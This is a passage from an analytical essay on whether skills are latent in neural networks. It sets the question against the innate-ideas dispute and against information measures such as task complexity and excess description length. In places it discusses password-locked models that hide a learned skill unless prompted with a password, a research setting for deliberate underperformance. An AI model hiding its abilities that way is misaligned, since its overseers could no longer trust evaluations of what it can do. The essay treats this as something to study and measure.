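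Even with all the rules in place, the model has no particular skill. To make it add two numbers, somebody has to write an addition program into the string. Likewise, a new computer with no software can't play chess, though it could run a chess program. A universal machine can run any program it is given, but an evaluator wants to know which programs are already there. Programmability is more useful to the evaluator because it differs between networks. Llama 4 could take the rules as text, while the random models needed a codebook made for them.

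### What the random weights contribute

In all these experiments, the random weights came from a process that had no access to the task, so they can't contain information about it. Whatever makes the network balance parentheses rather than do something else must come from the added part or from the network's general design. The design does matter, because Zhong and Andreas report that random recurrent networks, an older type, did not give access to these algorithms in the same way. The researchers could repeat the procedure with new random weights and get the same skill from a different mask, prompt or codebook. They would get a different skill if they kept the old weights and changed the training data.

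The objector can reply that the skill isn't in the added part either, because a mask made for one random network would produce nonsense on another. This is true, but the same can be said of a one-time pad, which encrypts a message by combining it with a random key of the same length. The encrypted text and the key each look random, and a reader needs both to recover the message. Even so, it would be strange to call the message latent in the key. The sender had the key before there was any message, and with a different encrypted text, the same key could have produced any other message of that length. A random network is in much the same position as the key if the right mask can turn it into any network of a given size.

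The bit counts for masks and codebooks are upper limits on the information these added parts contain, and the actual amount may be much smaller. The counts are most informative when they are small. If a few hundred bits were enough to make a network translate between two languages, nearly all of the skill would have to be in the network already. Vergara-Browne and colleagues base their general measure on this idea. None of the random networks here comes close to showing a complicated skill with so few added bits.

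### Rocks and walls

Philosophers have had a similar argument about ordinary objects. In *Representation and Reality* (1988), Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton, an abstract machine that moves between a limited number of states. Suppose the automaton goes through the states A, B, A. A rock is in a slightly different physical state at each moment, so if we label its first and third states "A" and its second "B", it goes through the same sequence. John Searle wrote in 1990 that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules has the same structure as the program. Both were attacking the idea that having a mind consists of carrying out the right computation.

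David Chalmers answered in 1996 that such a mapping is not enough, because it covers only the states that the rock actually went through. An object implements an automaton only if it would also have moved to the correct next state from a different starting state or with a different input. Chalmers added that for more complicated machines, each part of the machine's state must correspond to a separate part of the object. Putnam's labels fail these requirements. Someone must work out what the automaton does before assigning them, and the rock only has to keep changing.

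Prompts, embeddings and codebooks resemble Putnam's labels in that they are mappings somebody fitted to known answers. Unlike his labels, they also work on new inputs. Zhong and Andreas fixed their embeddings before they tested the network, which then added ten-digit numbers whose sum nobody had supplied. If the digits had been different, the random layers would have produced a different, correct sum. The codebook of Lewandowski and colleagues likewise stays the same for strings that nobody has worked through. The adapted networks therefore do what Chalmers requires, and they really do compute. The trained embeddings can't do addition without the random layers, whereas Putnam's labels would work just as well on any other rock.

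The objector is right that an untrained network contributes something to the task. It can combine its inputs in an enormous variety of ways, and training can select from these. But this ability is what lets a network learn, and it was there before anyone decided whether the network would add numbers or balance parentheses. If "latent" refers to this ability, every skill the network can learn is latent in it. A pretrained model may still have something the random network lacks, because its weights come from data and can contain information about a particular skill before anyone tries to bring it out.

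## How was the same objection answered in the dispute over innate ideas?

Philosophers in the seventeenth century argued over whether a person who can learn something already has it in some sense. Rationalists such as Descartes and Leibniz held that some knowledge is in the human mind from birth, while John Locke held that all knowledge comes from experience. One of Locke's arguments is almost the same as the objection to latent skills.

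### Locke's argument

Defenders of innate knowledge cited principles such as "Whatever is, is". Locke, in *An Essay Concerning Humane Understanding* (1690), replied that children and many adults have never thought of them. His opponents could answer that the principles are in the mind without the mind's noticing. Locke argued that if "in the mind" means only that the mind is capable of knowing a truth, then every truth that anyone learns is innate, and so is every truth that a person could have learned but died without learning. He called describing truths as innate in this sense "a very improper way of speaking", since nobody had denied that people can learn things. He thought that people acquire knowledge through an innate capacity to learn.

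The argument has the same form as the objection to latency:

1. A truth is innate in a mind if the mind can come to know it.
2. The mind can come to know every truth that it ever learns.
3. So every truth that a person ever learns is innate.

Replacing "truth" with "skill", "mind" with "network" and "innate" with "latent" turns this argument into the objection. In both versions the second premise is true by definition, so whether the argument succeeds depends on the first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Historical Controversies Surrounding Innateness* describes the result as a dilemma, in which innateness is obviously false if people must be aware of what is innate in them, and trivially true if a capacity to learn is enough. Evaluators face a similar dilemma. If a network shows a skill, the skill isn't latent, and if somebody has to bring it out, the objector will ask how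 it differs from anything else the network could learn.

### Leibniz's block of marble

Leibniz answered Locke in *New Essays on Human Understanding*, a dialogue in which Philalethes puts Locke's case and Theophilus puts Leibniz's. He finished it around the time Locke died in 1704. According to Jonathan Bennett, in *Leibniz's New Essays*, Leibniz left it unpublished partly because he had written it hoping Locke would reply.

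Theophilus bases one of his arguments on memory. People know many things they aren't thinking of, and they can't always recall them when they need to. So a mind can contain something without being aware of it, and having something without using it is different from merely being able to acquire it. Leibniz must then persuade Locke that a mind can also contain knowledge it was born with and isn't aware of. Someone who says that a pretrained model has latent skills needs only the part about memory, because the skills came from pretraining. The same is true of the password-locked model, which learned to add in training.

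Leibniz compares two blocks of marble to explain how a truth could be in the mind before anyone has thought of it. One block is uniform, so a sculptor could carve Hercules or any other figure from it equally well. The other has veins that mark out Hercules rather than other shapes. Leibniz thinks Hercules is in a way innate in the second block, though the sculptor must still work hard to uncover and polish the veins. In his view, truths are innate in people in the same way, as "a disposition, an aptitude, a preformation" and not as a bare possibility of understanding.

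This directly answers Locke's first premise. A sculptor can carve Hercules from either block, so his success doesn't show which block he had. The veined block differs because its structure singled out Hercules before the carving began. It should also take less labour to carve, because the sculptor can follow the veins. Leibniz similarly says that the mind's affinity with innate truths makes them easy and natural for it to grasp.

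How easily a skill can be brought out doesn't always show whether the network already has structure for it. Soapstone is easy to carve, but no easier to carve into Hercules than into Apollo. Similarly, fine-tuning teaches the letter cipher quickly but would teach any other key just as quickly, so the speed is no sign that the network already had this one. Conversely, a model locked with a long random password has the skill in its weights, although nobody is likely to guess the password. An evaluator who judges by effort should therefore compare the skill with others of the same kind and try more than one way of bringing it out.

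A block can also have too many veins. If thousands of them crossed in every direction, a sculptor who knew what Hercules looked like could pick out some that traced him and others that traced Apollo. The random networks in which Ramanujan and colleagues found image classifiers are much like this block, because the classifiers' ability came mostly from the choice of which weights to keep. The veins in Leibniz's example must therefore stand out to someone who doesn't already know the figure, though Leibniz doesn't say how clearly.

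Leibniz doesn't explain how to find veins in a mind either. He mocks philosophers who explain things by inventing faculties, comparing them to someone who says a watch tells the time by a "horological faculty" and needs no wheels. But his own evidence for innate structure comes mainly from what people can prove. Experience provides only instances, and no number of instances shows that something must always hold. The Greeks and Romans saw day and night alternate every twenty-four hours, but they would have been wrong to expect this near the North Pole. People know that the truths of arithmetic and geometry hold without exception, so Leibniz concludes that the proofs come from within the mind and that the senses only prompt it to look for them.

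Philalethes then makes Locke's objection that, by this reasoning, every reasonable proposition the mind can accept is already imprinted on it. Theophilus accepts this consequence for all of arithmetic and geometry, but not for truths of fact, which people must learn from experience. He can therefore still use the word "innate" to distinguish one kind of learnable truth from another. A randomly chosen cipher key resembles a truth of fact, because no amount of reflection would reveal it.

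But Leibniz also accepts a broader sense of "innate" that covers any truth the mind can derive from its basic innate knowledge, however difficult the derivation. By that standard, a network that could follow the rules of logic would have every provable theorem latent in it. This doesn't help an evaluator who wants to know which theorems the network could prove within a week.

### Aristotle's two kinds of ability

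Aristotle drew a related distinction about two thousand years earlier, in *De Anima* (*On the Soul*), and it doesn't depend on anything being innate. He describes three people who could each be called a knower. The first has never had a lesson, but belongs to a species that can acquire knowledge. The second has learned grammar, which here just means being able to read and write (Burnyeat 2002, *De Anima II 5*), and can use it whenever he wants unless something outside him interferes. The third is now using his knowledge to recognise a particular letter A. The traditional names for the first two conditions are first and second potentiality.

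The first person has to be changed by teaching before they can read, but the second can simply start reading. Aristotle thinks that using a skill doesn't alter someone, just as building a house doesn't alter the builder. He adds that whatever takes a person from having knowledge to using it shouldn't be called teaching. His distinction is close to the one between teaching a network a skill and eliciting a skill it already has.

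An untaught child can read in the sense that she could learn to, while a literate adult can read already. The objection to latency switches between these two senses of "can". A network can perform every learnable skill in the child's sense, but when evaluators call a skill latent, they mean something nearer to the adult's ability. The objector may reply that he has defined "latent" in the child's sense, but then his conclusion doesn't contradict anything the evaluators said.

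It is often harder to tell which kind of ability a network has. A network has no wishes, so "whenever he wants" has to be replaced by a condition on what other people type or change. Some cases fall in between. A woman who spoke Finnish as a small child and has forgotten it can't hold a conversation, but she may need months of lessons where a beginner needs years. A model that needs only a little fine-tuning may be in her position. One task can also involve both kinds of ability. A capable language model can apply a cipher key given in its prompt, much as the adult can read. If the key was chosen after pretraining and isn't in the prompt, the model would first have to learn it, as the child has to learn grammar.

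In *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) apply Aristotle's terms to pretrained models. They propose that a pretrained model already has expertise at many tasks in potentiality and that adaptation actualizes it. Their evidence is that adding the same trained vectors for every input produced most of the gain from fine-tuning. Citing the *Metaphysics*, they define potentiality as a capacity that a thing has without exercising it. This definition fits a child who can learn a skill as well as an adult who has learned it. In the child's sense, an untrained network has the same potentiality, so the proposal would be true of any network able to learn the tasks.

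They need the adult's sense, and two of their other statements suggest that they mean it. They report that the expertise forms during pretraining, and they treat a letter cipher as something a model can learn only from the adaptation data. Their models still don't quite match Aristotle's literate adult, who can read without further training, because somebody has to train the added vectors on examples of the task. We can't settle in Aristotle's terms whether this training reminds the network of something or teaches it something.

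### Which facts to hold fixed

David Lewis gave a general explanation of such double meanings in "The Paradoxes of Time Travel" (1976). He argued that saying something can happen means that it is compatible with certain facts, and that the context determines which facts. In his example, an ape can't speak Finnish because of its larynx and nervous system. Lewis's own larynx and nervous system allowed him to speak it, so in that sense he could, but he couldn't serve as an interpreter in Helsinki because he had never learned the language.

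Lewis used this to explain the case of Tim, a time traveller who tries to shoot his grandfather in 1921. Tim can do it given his rifle, his training and the clear line of fire, but he can't given that his grandfather lived until 1957. Lewis accepts either statement, as long as nobody switches between the two. He accuses fatalists of passing off facts about the future as relevant in order to conclude that people can do less than they think. Those who raise the objection to latency make the opposite mistake by leaving out facts that an evaluator would include, such as the network's present weights, and concluding that the network can do more than anyone thought.

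The table applies Lewis's account to the cipher and to Roger's password-locked model.

| What one holds fixed | Can a capable pretrained model write in a new random cipher? | Can the password-locked model add? |
|---|---|---|
| Only the size and design of the network | Yes | Yes |
| The weights, with any prompt allowed | Yes, if the prompt contains the key | Yes, with the password |
| The weights, with no prompt that supplies the skill | No | Yes |
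| The weights, with ordinary prompts only | No | No |

The answers differ only in the third row, where most evaluators would want to draw the line. Lewis's account gives no reason to favour that row over the others, but an evaluator's purpose may. A developer worried about misuse could hold fixed what a likely attacker would have, such as the weights, a thousand examples and a week of computing time. The question then has a definite answer, though it differs for each attacker.

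Compatibility may also be too weak a condition for ability. Brian Garrett (2026), in *Concluding Notes on "The Paradoxes of Time Travel"*, takes Lewis to mean logical compatibility, and points out that speaking Finnish is logically compatible with never having learned it. Adding compatibility with the laws of nature wouldn't be enough for networks, because an untrained network's weights and the laws of nature are both compatible with its producing a correct answer by luck, which hardly anyone would call an ability.

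Lewis tried a different account in notes that came to light after his death. As Garrett reports it, a person is able to do something if there is no obstacle, meaning something that would prevent it and "wouldn't go away if things were just a little different". Garrett rejects this account too, because there is no such obstacle to sitting and standing at the same time, which nobody can do. Applied to networks, the account at least makes ability depend on the size of the change needed, but it doesn't specify how large a change counts as "a little".

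### The normal course of events

Linguists revived the dispute over innate knowledge in the twentieth century, and the dispositional answer again counted too much as innate. In *The Idea of Innateness* (1975), Stephen Stich wrote that we should suspect any analysis that makes all knowledge innate, because it probably replaces an exciting claim about the mind with a humdrum one. He tested an idea from Descartes, who had compared innate ideas to gout that runs in a family, where babies have a disposition to get gout but don't yet have it. Roughly, a belief is then innate if it has been true from the beginning of a person's life that he would have it at the appropriate age "in the normal course of events".

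Stich found that the last phrase makes far too many beliefs innate. In the normal course of events, children come to believe that things fall when dropped and that water quenches thirst, so these beliefs would count. He considered requiring that a belief arise in every physically possible course of events, including a childhood without gravity or water, but thought that this risked counting too few beliefs as innate. The boundary is vague even for diseases. If a chemical in the local drinking water makes someone ill, one could say that he has an innate disease, which he can prevent by avoiding the water, or that he is susceptible to the chemical. Stich asks which description would apply if the cause were nitrogen in the air.

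Evaluators have the same difficulty if they define latent skills as those that appear under normal or reasonable adaptation. If every developer began to fine-tune models on a large collection of laboratory protocols before testing them, that fine-tuning would become normal. Any skill it taught would then count as latent in the pretrained models, even though those models were the same as before.

Muhammad Ali Khalidi, in *Nature and Nurture in Cognition*, replaces the appeal to normal conditions with a comparison between the information in a person's experience and the information in the resulting ability. If the experience contains too little to account for the ability, the rest must come from the person. This develops a "triggering model" that Stich had first made explicit. Khalidi concedes that there may be "no ready way of measuring informational content", and argues in *Innate Cognitive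 Capacities* that the two can be compared without numbers. Measurement is more practical for a network than for a child, because an evaluator can keep the exact weights, prompts and training examples and try to count the bits that somebody has to add before the skill appears.

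## How long a program must be added to the network?

An evaluator needs a common unit to compare how much training examples, new weights and prompts add to a network. It isn't obvious, for example, whether a thousand examples add more than a million weights. Vergara-Browne and colleagues treat every adaptation as a computer program that can use the network, and they measure the program's length in bits. If a short program is enough for a task that would need a very long one without the network, the network must already contain most of what the task requires.

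### The dispute over post-training

The measure came out of a dispute about post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that turn a pretrained model into an assistant. In 2023 Zhou and colleagues, who obtained the well-known result with a thousand examples, proposed that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that post-training mainly teaches it which style and format to use with people. They called this the superficial alignment hypothesis. It is close to the claim that an assistant's skills are latent in the pretrained model.

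*A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) calls the hypothesis a dominant view, and some evidence from inside networks supports it. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) tested whether models could judge the truth of statements, including negated ones. Every pretrained model's internal states distinguished true statements from false ones almost perfectly, but several models did not use this distinction in their answers until post-training fixed the problem. Laubrock adds that post-training changes more than the last stages of processing and can make a judgment worse as well as better.

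Critics have pointed to skills that need more than light fine-tuning. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx, in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, found that scores in mathematics, coding and reasoning keep rising with the number of fine-tuning examples, following a power law. Chen and colleagues retrained only a model's output layer and found this was not enough for school mathematics. Critics and supporters used different tests for what a model had already learned, and the hypothesis did not specify one.

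### Task complexity

A task, in the sense of Vergara-Browne and colleagues, consists of a set of possible inputs, a probability for each, and a rule for scoring outputs. In school mathematics the inputs are word problems, and an output scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. A program's score on the task is its average over the inputs. The complexity of task T at a target score δ is the length of the shortest self-contained program P that reaches the target:

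C(T_δ) = min { length(P) : score(P) ≥ δ }.

If the program may also read a network's weights θ, free of charge, the definition becomes

C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score(P with θ) ≥ δ }.

The information that the network holds about the task is the difference between them:

I(T_δ ; θ) = C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ).

The information a network holds about a task is never negative, because a program can always ignore the weights. It also can't exceed C(T_δ), so it must be small if the task is simple.

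These definitions extend Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. They include a target score because a skill has to work on many inputs, and getting 90% of them right may take far less information than getting all of them right.

The subtraction gives the right answer for the letter cipher. A self-contained program for the cipher needs only the 88-bit key and a line or two of code that swaps letters. A pretrained model barely shortens this program, so it holds almost no information about the cipher, no matter how quickly fine-tuning would teach it. The password-locked programming model is at the other extreme. A short program can add the password to the start of every prompt, but nobody knows a short self-contained program that writes code from English descriptions.

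In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is that, for many complex tasks of practical interest, adding a short program to a pretrained model is enough to get a high score.

### Turning adaptations into programs

There is no general method for finding the shortest program, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues build programs in several ways and keep the best. The length of a program is the size of its script plus the size of any file it loads. Their machine is a Python interpreter with all its libraries, so the standard code for running a language model doesn't count toward the length.

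For prompting, the file contains a few worked examples, sometimes with an explanation of the task. The program compresses this text with arithmetic coding, using the network's own predictions. A token to which the network gives probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits, so examples that the network predicts well add little to the program's length.

For fine-tuning on data, the file contains compressed training examples. The program decodes one batch, trains the network on it, and uses the updated network to decode the next batch, so examples tend to take fewer bits as the network learns. For a LoRA update, the file contains the trained numbers, stored at 16 bits each. One variant also learns how many numbers to use and how precisely to store them.

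Some changes that seem small are large when measured in bits. Earlier researchers had compressed the effect of fine-tuning to about one bit per weight and concluded that fine-tuning adds little information. For SmolLM3, which has three billion weights, that is about three billion bits. The largest fine-tuning data set in these experiments takes up about 30 million bits, so a program could include the whole data set and redo the training while being about a hundredth as long.

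### What untrained weights can hold

The definitions lead to a direct answer to the objection. Suppose that c bits of code and random seed are enough to generate a network's untrained weights. Take the shortest program that uses those weights to reach score δ on task T. Now write a new program that first generates the weights and then runs the old program on them. The new program reaches the same score without needing the network as an input, and it is only about c bits longer. The shortest self-contained program can't be longer than this one, so

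C(T_δ) ≤ C(T_δ | θ) + c,

and therefore

I(T_δ ; θ) ≤ c,

apart from a small constant for joining the two pieces of code. Vergara-Browne and colleagues prove the general version, in which the Kolmogorov complexity of the weights takes the place of c.

The size of the network does not appear in this bound. Seven billion untrained weights take up 112 billion bits at 16 bits each, but a pseudorandom number generator can produce them all from a seed of, say, 64 bits. The code around it is short too, given that the scripts in these experiments take between 2,080 and 8,376 bits. An untrained network of this size therefore holds at most a few thousand bits about mathematics, translation, biological weapons or anything else. (Weights set by real coin flips would have no short description and would escape the bound, but developers don't set weights that way.)

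Any adaptation that makes the untrained network perform a complicated skill must contain all but a few thousand bits of the information the skill requires, though the objector can still say that such an adaptation exists. The same holds for the mask that turned a random network into an image classifier, since a self-contained program only slightly longer than the mask could classify the images equally well. The bound is less useful for the random transformers that learned to balance parentheses, because a complete program for that task takes about 800 bits, which is probably less than c.

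*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) proposes a similar test for the claim that a waterfall plays chess under a suitable interpretation, which is related to Searle's claim about his wall. To get chess moves from the waterfall, one would need an algorithm that encodes positions as states of the water and decodes later states as moves. The essay conjectures that any such algorithm could be replaced by one that plays equally well without the waterfall, using similar time and memory. For untrained weights, the derivation above proves something close to this, because the program can make its own copy of the weights.

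For a pretrained model, the bound is much looser. Regenerating the seven billion weights of Olmo3-7B would take its pretraining text, about 24 terabytes, plus code and a seed. The bound therefore allows the model to hold billions of bits about a task, but doesn't prove that the model holds any.

### Results for Olmo3 and SmolLM3

Vergara-Browne and colleagues measured program lengths for SmolLM3 and two sizes of Olmo3, models whose developers published the weights and training data. Without adaptation, the pretrained models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, a standard test. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised the score of the largest model, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. Judging by the sizes of the scripts, roughly half or more of that program must be ordinary code. In English-to-French translation, a 3,992-bit program raised Olmo3-7B's BLEU score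 from 22.63 to 34.43.

Higher scores require much longer programs. Olmo3-32B needed about 1.2 million bits to reach 78.4% in mathematics, roughly 275 times as many as it needed for a score six percentage points lower. Even the longest programs did not score much higher. This reconciles the findings of Raghavendra and colleagues with the hypothesis, since a model can hold most of the information it needs for 72% and still require much more for each further gain. It also explains why the definition includes a target score.

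The comparison with untrained weights came out as the objection's critics would hope. The best score that any of the methods reached in mathematics with an untrained Olmo3-7B was 1.1%, against 67.6% with the pretrained model. On IFEval, a test of following simple rules such as writing only in lowercase, the best scores were 26.6% and 68.5%. (An untrained network probably satisfies some of these rules, such as avoiding commas, by accident.)

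The 1.1% limit applies only to the programs that the methods found. A program of about 112 billion bits could overwrite the untrained weights with the pretrained ones, and the network would then also score 67.6%. The training runs did not produce this program because they used hundreds of thousands of mathematics problems rather than trillions of tokens of general text. So the gap between the two scores doesn't measure the information in the pretrained weights, but it is strong evidence that pretraining supplied something that the mathematics problems could not.

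A high score is not evidence of a latent skill if the added program is long enough to supply the skill itself. The pretrained SmolLM3 reached its best mathematics score, 58.4%, only with a program of about 50 billion bits, roughly the length needed to write down all three billion of its weights. A self-contained program of about that length could do equally well, so this score is no evidence that the pretrained weights held anything about the task.

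Post-training sharply reduced the length of program needed. The pretrained Olmo3-7B needed a program of about five million bits to reach its best score in mathematics and 25 million to reach its best score on IFEval. After post-training, programs longer than about ten thousand bits hardly improved the scores. Post-training also raised SmolLM3's best mathematics score from 58.4% to 82.8%.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues interpret this as evidence that post-training makes accessible what the model learned in pretraining. But by their own definition, when the required program gets shorter, the network's information about the task has grown by the same amount. If the measured lengths are close to the shortest possible, post-training added about five million bits about school mathematics to Olmo3-7B, and the model may have learned some of that mathematics during post-training. The developers of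 both models had included training data for GSM8K and IFEval in post-training. Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge that this could partly explain the drop. To separate the two effects, they also ran the comparison on translation and on a test of inference between sentences.

### Upper bounds and the choice of machine

Task complexity is uncomputable, so every length in these experiments is an upper bound on the length needed. Failing to find a short program doesn't prove that none exists, because there may be a better prompt or a smaller update that nobody has tried. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried to shorten their programs by combining training data with a few adjustable numbers, without success. They couldn't tell whether their lengths were already close to the minimum or the idea was a poor one.

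The information a network holds about a task, I(T_δ ; θ), is even harder to estimate, because it also depends on the length of the shortest program that works without the network. Vergara-Browne and colleagues have no good estimate of that length, so they measure only C(T_δ | θ). That measurement alone can't distinguish a latent skill from an easy one. The cipher needs only a short program with or without the network, so it doesn't count as latent. They presume that no short self-contained program exists for school mathematics, which is plausible but unproven, since such a program would have to understand ordinary English. They also suggest that I(T_δ ; θ) could measure how much releasing a model's weights helps with a dangerous task, which would be very useful if somebody could estimate it.

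The lengths also depend on the programming language. A standard theorem shows that switching from one general-purpose language to another changes the complexity of every task by at most a constant, because a translator of fixed length can convert programs between them. The constant may be enormous, however. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) takes a long random string that has no short program in a given language, and adds to the language a single short command that prints it. The string has almost no complexity in the extended language.

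One could likewise add a command to the language that solves school mathematics. Vergara-Browne and colleagues point out that a library containing an entire adaptation would have the same effect, and say they used no such library. A language that existed before anyone chose the task is unlikely to contain the answer by accident. Even so, differences of a few thousand bits mean little, because another reasonable language could reverse them. A change of language is much less likely to reverse a fall from five million bits to ten thousand.

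### Chess and exhaustive search

A program can be very short and still be useless. *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) describes a type of program that examines every possible line of play. If it follows every line to the end of the game and assumes the best reply at each turn, it plays perfectly. Such a program needs little more than the rules. *Toledo Nanochess* (Toledo, 2010) presents a working chess program that handles all the legal moves in 1,257 characters, or about 10,000 bits. A version with no limit on how far it looks ahead could be about as short.

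A chess program that searched every possible game would take too long to make even its first move. Each position has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives about a thousand possibilities, and a game of 40 moves gives 1,000^40, or 10^120. According to Tsan-sheng Hsu (2025), in *Shannon's 1950 chess paper*, a machine that examined one line every microsecond would need more than 10^90 years for its first move. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* uses a much lower figure of about 10^60 steps for perfect play, which would still take about 10^43 years at a billion steps a second.

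Task complexity ignores running time, so the complexity of perfect chess is at most about 10,000 bits, and no network can hold more than that much information about perfect chess. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) describes a network with 270 million weights that plays at grandmaster level without searching ahead. It was trained on up to 15.3 billion evaluations by the chess program Stockfish. Under this definition, almost nothing in the network's weights would count as information about perfect chess.

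The argument about untrained weights leads to the same problem. AlphaZero learned to play board games at a superhuman level by playing against itself, given only the rules. The rules and the training algorithm are short, so a short program can regenerate its *trained* weights, and the bound c is small for them too. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) notes that the standard theories of information therefore imply that AlphaZero learned little or nothing, and rejects that conclusion as plainly wrong.

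Many other skills have short, slow programs. Whenever a short program can recognize a correct answer, another short program can find one by trying every possible answer. Such skills include factoring large numbers, proving theorems in a formal system, and writing code that passes tests supplied with the task. A measure that treats them all as almost present already, because their programs are short, would miss some of the skills that evaluators worry about most.

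### Adding a time limit

One remedy is to count only programs that finish within a time limit. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* traces time-limited versions of Kolmogorov complexity to the 1970s and notes that exhaustive search plays chess very poorly in any reasonable time. In *From Grind to Grasp*, Sunehag (2026) defines work-bounded complexity as the length of the shortest input with which a given system reaches a stated level of performance within a stated amount of work. When less work is allowed, the input may have to be longer, because it must supply what the system no longer has time to compute.

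Sunehag illustrates the exchange with a search for a secret string of n bits, which works equally well for a random password. If the input gives the first λ bits, the search must test up to

2^(n − λ)

candidates. For a password of 40 bits, that means about a trillion tests with no hint and about a million with a 20-bit hint. Every bit added to the program halves the work.

The answer to the objection survives this change. Let C_t be task complexity when a program may take at most t steps on each input, and suppose that the untrained weights take g steps to generate. The rewritten program needs g extra steps, so

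C_(t+g)(T_δ) ≤ C_t(T_δ | θ) + c.

For untrained weights, g is small because a computer can generate billions of pseudorandom numbers quickly. The untrained network therefore saves a programmer at most c bits and a little running time. For AlphaZero, g is the length of the entire training run. A program that must move within a minute can't repeat that run first, so the bound no longer implies that the trained weights are nearly worthless. Like a chess endgame table, they store the results of computation that has already been done. The rules of chess fully determine the table, but producing it takes an enormous amount of computation.

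A time limit makes the information in a network depend on the resources of whoever uses it, and Finzi and colleagues accept the same consequence for their own measure. We must also choose the limit, along with a target score and a maximum program length. Vergara-Browne and colleagues plot the whole relation between length and score instead of choosing a cut-off, which leaves open whether the distinction needs one.

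A time limit doesn't help with skills whose programs are both short and fast. Roger's first password-locked models added one-digit numbers, which takes a single line of Python. By this measure, they hold almost no information about addition, although Roger deliberately trained them to add. Task complexity is therefore a poor test of whether a simple skill is latent. This may matter little to evaluators, since anyone who wants a one-line program can write it without the network.

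A more serious objection is that the program's length leaves out the work of finding the program. Vergara-Browne and colleagues trained their LoRA updates for mathematics on 395,000 problems, but only the numbers in the finished update count toward the length. Sunehag treats the work of producing a capable system as a separate quantity, "acquisition depth", and notes that it can be far lower when training starts from a pretrained model. Program length may be a fair measure of the obstacle for an attacker who can download a finished update, but an attacker who has to make the update also needs the examples and the computing time.

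## How much must the network learn from examples?

Program length can't distinguish Roger's locked model from a model that never learned to add, but the two should differ in how much they have to learn from examples. Donoway and colleagues measure this with excess description length (EDL), the number of bits of generalizable information a network takes from its training examples. Information is generalizable if it helps the network predict the answers to new examples.

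### The cost of sending a label

In supervised training, each example pairs an input with a correct output, called its label. If the network gives the label a probability p before training on it, its loss on that example is log₂(1/p). This is also the number of bits it takes to send the label in the best code based on the network's predictions. A label takes 1 bit if its predicted probability is 50%, about 0.01 bits if it is 99%, and about 6.6 bits if it is 1%.

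Suppose Alice has fine-tuned a network and wants Bob to have the same one. Sending the new weights could take billions of bits. But Bob already has the original network, all the inputs without their labels, and the exact training procedure, so Alice only needs to send the labels. She encodes the first label using the network's prediction and sends it. She and Bob both train their copies on that example, use the updated network to encode and decode the second label, and repeat this for the remaining labels. Bob can then train on all the examples as many times as Alice did, and he ends up with her network. Vergara-Browne and colleagues used nearly the same method to compress the training examples in their programs.

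Some of the bits Alice sends do nothing for the network. If the labels are noisy, even the finished network can't fully predict them, and that part of the cost never goes away. EDL therefore subtracts what the same number of new labels would cost under the finished network:

EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n · L_test.

Here ℓᵢ is the loss on example i just before the network first trains on it, n is the number of examples, and L_test is the finished network's average loss on fresh examples. Anyone with a test set and a log of the losses from the first pass through the data can compute this measure. An older measure, surplus description length, instead subtracts n times the lowest loss that any setting of the weights could reach, which researchers usually don't know.

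### A thousand yes-or-no labels

Suppose three networks are each trained on 1,000 yes-or-no questions. Each starts by giving both answers equal probability, so its loss is 1 bit per question. Two of them end with a loss of 0.1 bits per question, which is the loss of a network that gives its answers a probability of 98.7% and is right 98.7% of the time.

| What happens to the loss | Cost of the labels on the first pass | 1,000 × final loss | EDL |
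|---|---|---|---|
| It drops from 1 bit to 0.1 after one example | 1 + 999 × 0.1 = 100.9 | 100 | 0.9 bits |
| It falls evenly from 1 bit to 0.1 | about 1,000 × 0.55 = 550 | 100 | about 450 bits |
| It stays at 1 bit because the labels are random | about 1,000 | 1,000 | about 0 bits |

The network whose loss drops suddenly and the one whose loss falls steadily end at the same loss, so a test given afterward can't distinguish them. But the network that improves after one example got less than one bit of information from the data, while the steady learner got 500 times as much. The rest of what the first network needed must have come from its weights or the training procedure.

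The usual evidence that a network can be trained toward anything is that networks can fit random labels, as Zhang and colleagues' networks did. But a network can't predict random labels when it first sees them, and however well it memorizes them later, it can't predict new ones either. Its error is the same in both cases, and EDL subtracts one from the other, so memorized random labels don't count toward EDL.

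The objector can exclude random lists and consider only learnable skills, just as he excluded arbitrary functions earlier. EDL then varies between skills, and may be one bit for one skill and a million bits for another. Even for a single skill, it changes with the network's starting weights, which the objection does not account for.

A low EDL suggests a latent skill only when the network also improves a lot. Random labels have an EDL of about zero, and so does a skill that the network already shows, because there is nothing left to learn.

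EDL can also be negative. Suppose a network memorizes the random labels so thoroughly that it assigns 99% probability to one answer on every new question, and is right half the time. Each new label then takes 3.3 bits on average to encode, which makes EDL about −2,300 bits. Donoway and colleagues prove that average EDL is never negative if no training step is expected to worsen the network's predictions on new examples. Overfitting breaks this condition, so anyone using EDL has to stop training before the network overfits.

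### Why one example can be enough

The letter cipher provides a check on the formula. Suppose an ideal learner knows that each letter has a fixed substitute but doesn't know the key. Its loss is log₂ 26, or 4.7 bits, on the first letter it sees, log₂ 25 on the next new letter, and so on, and zero on repeated letters. The total is log₂(26!), about 88 bits, and the final loss is zero, so EDL is exactly the length of the key. A real network trained by gradient descent would probably need more bits.

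Now suppose a model can already write in all 26 ciphers that shift the alphabet by a fixed number of places, and only has to learn which one the task requires. A single enciphered letter provides the 4.7 bits it needs to identify the cipher. Donoway and colleagues call this hypothesis collapse. The learner begins with m equally likely rules, and one well-chosen example eliminates all but one of them. They think elicitation often works like this, with an example determining which of several ways a pretrained model responds to a task.

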